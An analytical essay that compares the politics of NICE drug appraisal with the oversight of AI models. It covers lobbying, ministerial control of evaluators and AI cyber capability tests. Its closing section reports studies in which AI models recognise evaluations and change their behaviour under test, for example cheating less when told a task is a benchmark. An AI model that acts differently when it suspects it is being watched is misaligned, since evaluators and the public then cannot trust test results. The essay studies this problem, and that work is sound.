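Nobody knows how long the fund's patients lived, because hospitals did not have to report outcomes until April 2014. Even in 2014–15, only 7% of the records included an outcome summary. Aggarwal, Fojo and colleagues (2017), in *Do patient access schemes for high-cost cancer drugs deliver value to society?*, therefore had to judge the fund mostly from earlier trials. They looked at 47 uses of 29 drugs that the fund covered in January 2015. For 18 of these uses (38%), trials had found a statistically significant gain in survival, and the median gain was 3.1 months.

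A drug can be worthwhile without a proven effect on survival. But on oncologists' scales of clinical benefit, only 23 of the 47 uses met the American standard and nine met the European one. The four drugs that accounted for most applications had 18 approved uses between them. In January 2015 the fund dropped 13 of these for lack of evidence, although the evidence had not changed since it approved them. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that the fund had not delivered meaningful value to patients or society.

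The Cancer Drugs Fund closed in March 2016. Its replacement pays for promising drugs for a limited time while their value is uncertain, according to King's College London's *Cancer Drugs Fund 'failed to deliver meaningful value to patients and society'* (2017).

### The patients nobody can identify

Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs*, tried to measure what other patients lose when the NHS buys new drugs. They studied 183 drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020, and multiplied each drug's benefit and extra cost per patient by the number of people who took it. The drugs added about 3.75 million QALYs and cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion. The government's health department estimates that the NHS produces one QALY for every £15,000 it spends on existing services. On that basis:

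£75.1 billion ÷ £15,000 = 5 million QALYs

The drugs would therefore have left the population about 1.25 million QALYs worse off. Cancer drugs accounted for a net loss of 0.87 million, while drugs for infections produced a net gain.

The result depends heavily on the £15,000 estimate. At about £20,000 per QALY, the gains and losses almost cancel out. At £30,000, the drugs produce a net gain of about 1.25 million QALYs. The manufacturers' trade body, the ABPI, rejects the £15,000 estimate. Writing for the ABPI in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, Jordan argues that it relies on incomplete data about deaths and that other plausible assumptions would put it within NICE's threshold range. She also objects that the NHS does not usually cut services to pay for drugs, and that the study ignored the rebates manufacturers pay to the government.

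The doubts about the £15,000 are the strongest of these objections. Rebates probably matter less, because Naci and colleagues found that they were fairly low during the years they studied. Even if the NHS closes nothing to pay for a drug, it cannot spend that money on something else. NICE accepts that new drugs displace other services, but says the effect varies. Naci told Euronews (2024) that the researchers had estimated the total loss without tracing it to particular kinds of care. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but NICE has good reason to worry about it whenever the NHS pays a high price for a drug.

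Nearly all the lobbying over NICE's threshold is for raising it, Daniel Howdon, a health economist at Leeds, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at population health displacement versus benefits*. He explained that the people who gain from an expensive drug are identifiable and get a lot of attention, while the people who miss out on other care are just as real but can't be identified.

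Naci and colleagues suggest stating the trade-off in each decision. In 2010 NICE approved Herceptin for advanced stomach cancer at £43,206 per QALY. They estimate that other patients would lose 2.88 QALYs for every QALY these patients gained, and NICE could have told the public this.

### Who plays each part in AI

In AI, developers are the equivalent of manufacturers, and the people who use their models are the equivalent of patients. Users benefit from a new model as soon as it comes out, and they notice when a company withdraws one. The equivalent of the unseen NHS patients are the people a dangerous model might one day harm, many of whom may never have used it. Developers and users can complain the same day an evaluator delays a model, but the future victims of a wrongly cleared model can't, because they don't yet know they will be harmed.

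The comparison isn't exact, because delay can also have unseen victims, such as patients who would have benefited from research that a better model made possible, and some people harmed by AI are highly visible. In September 2025, parents whose teenage children had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Evaluators can learn from such testimony about dangers their tests missed, much as NICE learns from patients. But nobody can testify about having been harmed by a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so public pressure may lead evaluators to focus on harms that have already occurred.

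### Lobbying over audits

AI developers have lobbied over evaluation requirements. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits of the most advanced models. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should make rules on such risks, and the governor vetoed it. An early version of the law that followed, SB 53, also required audits, but legislators removed that requirement in 2025. TechCrunch noted at the time that technology companies had fought similar requirements elsewhere as too burdensome.

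By September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, had told lawmakers that the company supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including a requirement for independent audits of the largest developers. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The FRONTIER Act would also override many state laws on catastrophic risk. OpenAI had wanted relief from state laws before it supported audits. In March 2025 it proposed that the White House shield developers from hundreds of state AI bills in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. The FRONTIER Act would require more of developers because its audits would be compulsory.

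Developers have reasonable arguments for a single national law. Complying with fifty sets of rules is expensive, especially for small companies, and federal agencies know more than states about weapons and foreign threats. Developers also warn that conflicting rules could slow American companies in their competition with China. Another argument is that competent auditors are scarce, and repeating the same audit for several states would waste their time.

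Because the FRONTIER Act leaves its conflict-of-interest rules until later, developers could get protection from state laws before anyone knew how strict the federal system would be. Congress could avoid this by delaying that protection until the Under Secretary had published the rules and licensed enough evaluators to do the work. A developer that mainly wanted consistent rules would have little reason to object.

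### Election money

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, according to its filings. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political network with more than $100 million in commitments to spend on elections. It favours a national framework for AI regulation over separate state laws. It first set out to defeat Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator.

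Brockman gave his own money, and OpenAI did not contribute. Leading the Future argues that differing state rules would hold back American innovation and help China. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic said that AI companies have a responsibility to make sure the technology serves the public.

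This spending is aimed at legislators, so it could affect evaluators before they examine any models. A legislator who has watched a colleague face a multimillion-dollar campaign may decide not to propose an audit requirement. Such an effect would be very hard to measure because the bills would never be introduced.

### Who funds the advocates

Almost nobody lobbies for NHS patients whose care is displaced by spending on new treatments, but several well-funded groups campaign on behalf of people whom AI might harm. Their money often comes from a few wealthy donors. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Coefficient Giving, which supports many AI safety organisations, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who was also an early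 investor in Anthropic.

That investment doesn't show that Coefficient Giving's grantees favour Anthropic. But Mandeville and colleagues found that NICE's committees were even less likely to know about money from a drug's competitors than about money from its manufacturer. An AI evaluator that asked advocates only about funding from the developer under review could also miss funding from that developer's competitors.

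Developers fund non-profits too. In 2025 OpenAI's foundation awarded about $40 million to more than 200 community organisations in the United States. Most recipients probably have no interest in audits, but if one comments on a draft report about an OpenAI model, readers should know about the grant.

In 2025 OpenAI tried to find out who funded its critics by sending subpoenas to several non-profits, including Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, who was suing the company, was behind their opposition. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics. A routine disclosure rule would be fairer. It could require every organisation that submits evidence to an AI evaluator to report any money from developers, their investors or their rivals, and what share of its income this makes up, while letting small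 donors stay anonymous.

### Users who want their model back

Users have already made an AI developer reverse a decision. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o's warmth, and some said losing it was like losing a friend. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, and this time a similar campaign failed. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged their relatives' delusions or suicides. Both the users who wanted to keep the model and the families who sued described a chatbot that felt like a close companion.

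In this dispute the company and its users were on opposite sides, whereas manufacturers and patient groups usually want the same decision from NICE. If a government suspended a popular model over an evaluator's warning, the developer and its users would probably both oppose the suspension. The developer could contact millions of people through the product, which no drug manufacturer can do. The evaluator would then be defending people who might be harmed, while facing opposition from users who had already lost something they valued.

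An AI evaluator should still hear from users, because they know how people rely on a model and what they would lose if it were suddenly withdrawn. It could take their evidence without giving them a vote, as NICE does with patients who speak to its committees. For less urgent risks, it could recommend withdrawing a model gradually. When NHS England removed drugs from the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2015, patients who were taking them could continue.

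## Ministers, legislatures and the survival of evaluators

An evaluator that resists pressure from companies and campaigners is still vulnerable to the government that created it. Ministers can change its rules, replace its leaders or stop its funding, and a company that can't persuade the evaluator has good reason to ask them to. NICE used the same cost-effectiveness threshold for more than 20 years, until the British government agreed in a trade deal to raise it.

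### The US-UK drug deal

On 1 December 2025 the British and American governments announced an agreement on medicines. The United States would charge no tariffs on British drugs and medical devices for three years, and the NHS would pay 25% more for new branded drugs. BMJ Group (2026) reports that the British government planned to do this by raising NICE's threshold from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000. It would also cut the rebate that manufacturers pay on branded drug sales from 23% in 2025 to 14.5%, and increase spending on new medicines from 0.3% of GDP to at least 0.6% by 2036.

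NICE expected the higher threshold to add only two to five approvals a year, since it already recommends more than 90% of the drugs it evaluates. Much of the extra money will therefore probably go on drugs the NHS would have bought anyway. If a committee accepted that the imaginary lung drug adds 0.6 QALY, the manufacturer could now charge up to £21,000 extra per patient at the top of the threshold range, up from £18,000.

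Some patients have gained. In September 2026 NICE approved Enhertu for a type of breast cancer after a two-year delay. Pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS* attributes the approval to the new threshold. The ABPI, the manufacturers' trade body, estimated in November that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The estimate does not account for patients who may lose other care.

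Estimates of that loss are much larger but less certain. In July 2026 Cross and colleagues calculated in the BMJ that the deal would divert £44.7 billion from other NHS care by the end of 2036 unless the government provided more money. They estimated that this could cause 229,000 extra deaths, compared with 137,000 from Covid-19 between March 2020 and June 2022. Karl Claxton, a health economist at York and former member of NICE's appraisal committee, had already led a study with similar findings. He told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that by 2033 "the excess deaths from this deal will be greater than Covid". The ABPI called the York research "fundamentally flawed", and the government said the deal would not take essential funding from frontline services.

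The BMJ estimate works out at one death for about every £195,000 diverted. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that the headline figure depends on a disputed estimate of what NHS money achieves elsewhere, and so has all of that estimate's uncertainty. Cross and colleagues also calculated the cost from the government's spending targets, so their figure does not show how much harm the new threshold alone will do.

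### Who should set the threshold?

Until 2026 NICE set its own threshold, so the government needed a new legal power to keep its promise. On 9 December 2025, eight days after announcing the deal, it began a five-week consultation on letting the health secretary set the threshold, though ministers had already told the United States how they would use the power. The government also proposed that NICE should no longer have to consult on changes to its methods that followed from a direction from the health secretary.

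DHSC received 203 responses, and 155 (76%) opposed dropping the duty to consult. Of the written comments on the first question, 40% raised concerns about political interference. When the department asked whether the power should be limited to the threshold, 57% disagreed, many because they did not want ministers to have the power at all. Some businesses disagreed because they wanted ministers to control more of NICE's methods. One suggestion was to let ministers lower the discount rate, which would make drugs with distant benefits look like better value.

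The government went ahead with both changes, but limited the power to the threshold for technology appraisals and the programme for very rare diseases. NICE would still choose its other methods, and its committees would decide on each drug. The government argued that the threshold was a matter of public policy because it reflects how much of the health budget should go to new treatments. If elected ministers made that choice, it said, NICE could not meaningfully consult on whether they were right. NICE could still consult on how to put the change into practice, and had begun doing so in January.

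This is a strong argument, and NICE accepts it. Nobody elected NICE's committees to decide how much care other patients should give up so that the NHS can buy new drugs. OHE's *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* also says that elected representatives should arguably make this choice, because they can weigh health against other aims such as attracting investment. (The ABPI founded OHE, the Office of Health Economics, in the 1960s.) Ministers who set the threshold themselves also find it harder to blame NICE for the results.

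Critics reply that the threshold is partly a matter of fact. Ministers can choose a higher number, but that doesn't reduce the health that other patients lose, and the health department's own estimate is that a QALY costs only £15,000 in existing services. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, said that spending on new branded medicines brings the population half the health benefit of spending on existing services, pharmaphorum reports.

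They also object to ministers' reasons for wanting the power. An article published by Bangor University (2026) calls the transfer of power "a far-reaching structural change" and links it to pressure to open the British market to American drug companies. Protecting exporters from tariffs is a legitimate aim, and governments sometimes give up one public benefit to get another. But voters can judge the bargain only if they know what they would give up, and the government has refused to publish its impact assessment, saying that publication could harm policy development, international relations and commercial interests.

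The government is probably right that ministers should set the threshold, but its secrecy undermines its argument, which depends on ministers answering to the public for their choice. OHE also points out that ministers have no clear process for receiving and reviewing evidence before they change the threshold again. They may soon be under pressure to change it. The tariff exemption lasts three years but the spending commitments run for ten, so the United States could ask for more when the exemption expires.

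For AI, the equivalent question is how much risk the public should accept for a model's benefits. The FRONTIER Act would leave much of that judgment to private evaluators. It would be better for ministers or legislators to set the limit openly and leave the evaluator to report how dangerous each model is. If ministers later raised the limit, the evaluator's estimates would stay the same and everyone could see that the policy had changed. NICE's committees still work this way. The lung drug costs £33,000 per QALY under either threshold, though this is above the old range and within the new one.

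### Parliament and the court case

Parliament had little chance to stop the change. The government laid the regulations before it on 3 March 2026 under the negative procedure, which lets regulations become law without a vote unless either House rejects them. They came into force on 24 March, and the new threshold took effect on 1 April. According to BMJ Group's *The UK government must publish a detailed impact assessment* (2026), the government published the full text of the deal only on the eve of the Easter weekend, so MPs could not read it until after the rules had changed.

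According to UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026), a House of Lords committee drew the House's attention to the regulations because of problems with the explanatory material. A joint committee of both Houses also flagged them. In April, 38 MPs signed a motion to annul the regulations, and a June motion to revoke them received 18 signatures. In September, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate, complaining that the government had estimated a cost of about £1 billion over the current spending period but had published nothing on later years, when most of the extra spending is due. One of the chairs, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic two months later for METR's unredacted assessment.

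Two campaign groups, Just Treatment and Global Justice Now, went to court. Their leaders, Nick Dearden and Diarmaid McDonald, announced the challenge in May (Dearden (2026), *The US pharma deal is a crime against UK healthcare*). They argued that the government had acted unlawfully and avoided parliamentary scrutiny. They also said that political control would expose drug prices to lobbying by manufacturers and the US government (Salud y Fármacos (2026), *Activistas presentan una impugnación legal por «apropiación ilegal de poder»*, a Spanish translation of the groups' statement).

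The government replied that it had acted lawfully, and the groups filed their claim. Their fundraising page, Just Treatment's *Resist Trump’s NHS attack* (2026), shows more than £44,000 in donations. According to its latest update, from 3 June, the groups were waiting for the court's permission to proceed with a full judicial review. No ruling seems to have followed.

Even a victory might not restore the old threshold for long, because the government could ask Parliament to make the same change through an Act. That would at least require a debate and a vote.

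### Replacing the people in charge

The British government changed NICE's rules and left its committees in place. Governments in Germany and Australia changed the people instead.

Peter Sawicki, a diabetes specialist, became IQWiG's first director in 2004 and often criticised drugs that manufacturers were promoting heavily. A new coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats took office in the autumn of 2009 and promised to review how the institute worked. In January 2010 the board of IQWiG's foundation decided not to renew Sawicki's contract, which ended that August. The public dispute centred on irregularities in his expenses, including the cost of his company car. His supporters thought politicians and the industry wanted a more accommodating director, and many doctors signed appeals to keep him.

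Both explanations may be partly true, because an expenses problem can give a board a reason to remove someone it already wanted to replace. IQWiG did not become obviously friendlier to industry. Its next director, Jürgen Windeler, came from the medical advisory service of the public health insurers and also had a reputation for demanding strong evidence. Germany then gave the institute more work through the 2011 law on new drugs. IQWiG kept its levy and legal duties, which may be why the change of director did less damage than Sawicki's supporters feared.

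The Australian government replaced much of its Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee at once. The committee had made enemies by refusing expensive drugs, and Pfizer had taken it to court over its advice on Viagra. In late 2000 the government changed the law on the committee's membership, and the health minister, Michael Wooldridge, appointed a new committee to start in 2001. The chair, Donald Birkett, and several other experienced members did not return. One of the new members was Pat Clear, a former drug industry lobbyist.

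The government argued that someone who understood the industry would be useful. NICE also has committee members from life sciences companies, so Clear's background alone doesn't show that the new committee was biased. Removing so many experienced members at once was probably more dangerous. New members would have to learn the work with few colleagues who remembered why the committee had refused earlier drugs, and they would know what had happened to their predecessors. Still, the committee recovered. Its new chair, the pharmacist Lloyd Sansom, stayed for about a decade, and the committee continued to reject drugs it considered poor value.

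### Three American agencies

The United States went further and closed two of its evaluators. Congress created the National Center for Health Care Technology in 1978 to assess medical technologies and advise Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, on which to cover. The American Medical Association thought doctors should make such judgments, and device manufacturers feared that the centre would hold back new products. The Reagan administration had little interest in defending it, and the centre lost its funding after about three years.

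The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, founded in 1989, came close to the same end. It paid for research on which treatments worked and brought together experts to write guidelines for doctors. In December 1994 one of its panels published a guideline concluding that few patients with acute back pain needed surgery. Spine surgeons attacked the panel's methods, and some lobbied Congress against the agency. A company that made screws for spinal operations went to court to stop the guideline.

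Republicans had just won control of Congress, and those in the House tried to abolish the agency. The surgeons were one reason, but many Republicans also associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health reforms, and the new majority was looking for programmes to cut. The agency survived with about a fifth less money. It then stopped writing guidelines and concentrated on reviewing evidence that other organisations could use to write their own. In 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, dropping the word "policy".

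That may have been the best choice available, but it rewarded the people who had attacked the agency. Any later evaluator could see that reviewing evidence was fairly safe but telling doctors what to do about it was not. An AI evaluator under similar pressure might keep its budget and staff and continue publishing test scores, but stop doing its most useful work, which is saying whether a model is too dangerous to release.

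The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology from the early 1970s, seemed much better protected. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats from both chambers, and its director had a six-year term. In 1995 the new Republican majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own spending, and the office cost about $22 million a year. Some Republicans also thought its work was slow or duplicated that of other bodies, and others remembered its criticism of President Reagan's missile defence plans. Congress stopped funding the office, and it closed that September.

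Congress closed the OTA by ending its funding, and never repealed the law that created it. A statute can make it awkward for a government to close an evaluator, but the evaluator still needs money every year. CAISI's supporters want Congress to write the centre into law. That would be an improvement, but the OTA lost its funding despite having a statute, a fixed term for its director and a balanced board. Its reports helped legislators in general, but too few of them would defend its funding when money was short.

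### Political control of AI testing in Washington

The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. That June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute and gave it a new mandate to concentrate on national-security risks, assess foreign models and help protect American companies from burdensome regulation abroad. This last task is hard to reconcile with testing the same companies' models. In February 2025, Britain had also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its own institute's name and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work.

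Neither government needed a legislative vote to change its institute's mandate, because neither institute was established by statute. Ministers who can redefine what an evaluator tests can prevent an unwelcome finding before anyone runs the test, which is harder to notice than suppressing a report because no report is written. A narrower mandate can still be sensible, since a small team can't test for everything.

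In 2026 the White House interfered more directly by removing CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days and later stopping the centre from publishing its assessments. Over the same period, the government took much more control over which models companies could release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for developers to voluntarily give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

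A government that can stop a release has a power that most AI evaluators lack, and the administration acted within days, far faster than an appraisal by NICE. But it has kept its testing framework secret, so developers can't tell in advance what they must show, and the public can't tell whether officials blocked a model because it was dangerous or because they disliked the company.

British ministers were much more open about the NICE threshold, despite the missing impact assessment. They had to make regulations, publish the number and report that most of the people they consulted had objected. NICE's committees kept publishing their reasons for each drug. Requiring American officials to publish a standard and an evaluator's findings before restricting an AI model, except in an emergency, would not stop them from acting on political grounds, but it would make those grounds harder to hide.

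### Dismissing the head of an agency

A common way to protect an agency from politics is to give its leaders fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for a good reason. The US Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1935. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without claiming that she had neglected her duties or done anything wrong. The Court let the dismissal stand in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

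The case changes little for CAISI, whose director never had this protection. It matters more for the stronger evaluator that some people want Congress to create. Congress can still set a seven-year term by law, but it can't rely on that term to keep the head of an executive agency in office after a quarrel with the president. The court has suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case because of its unusual structure and history, but an AI evaluator with power to investigate and fine developers would look much more like the FTC.

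Congress could instead put the evaluator in the legislative branch, as it did with the OTA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is a better model because its head serves a single 15-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. However, the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give that official executive powers. An evaluator built this way could examine AI models and publish its findings, but only another body could order a developer to withdraw a model. The United States may therefore have to separate assessment from decision for constitutional reasons, much as Germany did by choice.

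Under the FRONTIER Act, an administration that wanted lenient evaluation could pursue it without changing the law by appointing a lenient Under Secretary, who could then license lenient IVOs.

### Protections that slow a government down

No protection can stop a determined legislative majority from abolishing an evaluator, but good protections delay interference, make it public or make it politically riskier. Fixed terms do this best when they can't be renewed. Sawicki's contract came up for renewal a few months after an election, so the board could remove him by not renewing it. A single term of seven or eight years would have removed that option, and any temptation for a director to please the board as the contract neared its end. Committee members' terms should also end in different years. If Australia's law had required this, the minister could have replaced only a few members at a time.

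Multi-year budgets address the weakness that led to the OTA's closure. IQWiG's levy is safer still because parliament does not vote on it each year, though a legislature can change a levy too. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its funding from the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget. In 2025 Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau could receive, while the administration's appointees tried to shrink it from within. Secure funding does little to protect an evaluator from leaders who don't want it to do its job.

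Requiring ministers to publish their directions to evaluators would take little effort and would help almost anywhere. A law could let ministers direct an evaluator on general policy, but only in writing, with reasons and an estimate of the consequences. It could ban directions about a particular company or finding. Each direction would take effect only after a month or two, so that legislators had time to object. Under such a rule, the British government could still have raised NICE's threshold, but it would have had to publish its impact assessment first. The White House could not have quietly told CAISI to stop publishing. An emergency might justify an exception, provided the government published the direction soon afterwards.

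Several patrons can protect an evaluator if they want different things from it. IQWiG serves insurers, hospitals and doctors, and none of them can easily close it alone. The OTA's board included members of both parties, but all its patrons sat in Congress and could act together to save money by closing it. An AI evaluator would be safer if insurers, the armed forces, state governments and foreign regulators all used its reports, because each would lose something if it closed. It would also have to avoid promising each of them the findings they wanted.

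A country can spread the risk further by having more than one evaluator. When the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing, the UK institute and METR continued to report on American models. The three had different funders and answered to different people, so one order could not stop them all from publishing. But the UK institute and METR relied on developers for much of their access, and neither could require the US government to act on its findings.

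## Whether methods made for drugs can keep up with AI

Even a well-protected AI evaluator needs a consistent way to judge models. HTA agencies settle on their methods for judging drugs, and write them down in a manual, before any particular manufacturer has a stake in the choice.

The imaginary lung drug shows what a manufacturer could gain if these choices were negotiable. The drug adds 0.6 QALY compared with the treatment doctors now use. Suppose it adds 0.9 QALY compared with an older treatment that few doctors still prescribe. If its extra cost stayed at £19,800, using the older treatment as the comparator would lower its cost per QALY from £33,000 to £22,000. The manufacturer might also prefer a questionnaire mostly about breathing, or want to drop the projection in which the benefit ends when treatment does. NICE's rules on comparators, outcome measures and uncertainty allow little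 of this.

A manual also makes capture easier to detect. A critic of NICE can compare its committees' decisions with its written rules. If an AI evaluator has no written method, nobody can easily tell whether it has become more lenient.

### How NICE changes its manual

NICE used to update its manuals through infrequent full rewrites. After publishing the current manual in January 2022, it switched to smaller, single-subject updates, and it opened a four-week consultation on the first in June 2023. Updates have since become more frequent. NICE issued at least three versions of the manual between May 2025 and March 2026, the last dated the day before the new threshold took effect.

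Anyone can suggest a change through an online form that NICE opens for about two months a year. A panel of senior staff, with no outside members, meets twice a year to choose among the suggestions. A working group then reviews the evidence, drafts new wording and, where the law requires it, consults the public. In one consultation, NICE (2025) printed the existing wording beside each proposed change. NICE's board must approve any major departure from the existing approach, unless it delegates the decision to senior managers.

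NICE accepts that an update can take more than a year. It groups changes so that companies and committees don't face constantly shifting rules, though it can act faster if something is urgent. NICE can also take a long time to start work on a subject. The question of when to count the quality of life of patients' carers had already come up in Eisai's appeal over lecanemab, but NICE planned to start work on it only in 2026–27.

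Each revision also gives companies something to lobby over. A manual stops a manufacturer from bargaining over one drug, but the whole industry can still press for a more generous manual. *NICE's new methods*, a critique of the 2022 manual, argues that NICE has moved from guarding the NHS budget towards helping new products reach patients, and that the resulting harm to other patients may go unnoticed.

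### No common unit, and a product that keeps changing

An AI evaluator would struggle to begin writing such a manual, because it would first have to define what it was measuring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts how many steps of a simulated cyberattack a model completes. The security company Irregular counts solved challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Nobody knows how to convert either count into expected harm, or how to add it to a result on biological weapons.

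Developers have partly filled this gap with their own danger levels. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as "Critical" for hacking, and AISI concluded that its tests supported the rating. That check is useful, but OpenAI wrote the scale, whereas NICE doesn't let manufacturers define good value.

A drug also stays the same after approval, while a developer can change an AI model without renaming it. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a later version finished it in three of ten attempts, so anyone who relied on the first result would have underestimated that version.

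### Eight months of hacking tests

In April 2026 AISI's main cyber test was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. AISI warned at the time that attacking networks without defences would soon be so easy that it could not be used to tell the best models apart.

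It therefore built harder ones. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI made it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The Last Ones had a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that nobody deliberately planted one in Zero Energy. These are the results for the three tests:

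| Test | Model | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

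AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote on 1 December, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Real companies may therefore be harder to attack, but AISI still can't use Zero Energy to measure how much better the next model is at completing the attack.

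Zero Energy was useful because it clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, and evaluators can still use it to compare models' speed and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A model that passes an old test has also shown a dangerous ability, so the result isn't falsely reassuring.

When a developer wants to show that its model is still below some danger level and no remaining test is hard enough to settle the matter, the decision can easily come to depend on the judgment of the company's own staff. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes this happening at Anthropic. In one test of whether its model could automate research, the model sped up a task 427-fold, well above the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work. Because the formal tests no longer gave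 clear results, Anthropic relied mainly on general impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, which METR later criticised.

### Models that know they are being tested

An AI system may behave differently during an evaluation than it does in ordinary use, whereas a drug acts the same way inside a clinical trial as outside it. Patients and doctors may behave differently in a trial, so researchers often conceal who is taking the placebo.

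AI models are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked directly, these figures don't measure how often they identify tests unprompted.

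A model's awareness of being tested has already left one evaluator without a clear result. Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often wrote that it was probably in a test. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's real behaviour without many more experiments, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case of this kind in which the evaluator declined to issue an assessment. An evaluator more worried about its next contract could have reported that it found nothing wrong.

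It is less clear how much test awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. When peralice added one line telling the models that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger did the work in a couple of days and called it very tentative.

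In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose for the test did. A true purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

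*SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, also found mixed results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the study did not find that suspicion systematically changed outcomes. In one episode the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but guessed that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

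An evaluator therefore can't correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to its results, because the effect varies between models and can go in either direction. It also can't rely on a model's reasoning to reveal its suspicions. In August the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models gave slightly more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. The laboratory's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

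Test awareness also makes it risky to publish methods in full. NICE can publish its manual because doing so does not change how drugs work. Developers train AI models on public text, so a detailed manual could teach later models what each test is for. Knowing a test's purpose seems to affect models' behaviour more than knowing that a test is under way. An AI evaluator could publish how it chooses and scores tests but keep the tasks private.

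### A handful of developers

NICE deals with many manufacturers. If it bent a rule for one, the others would soon ask for the same treatment, so a small favour could become expensive.

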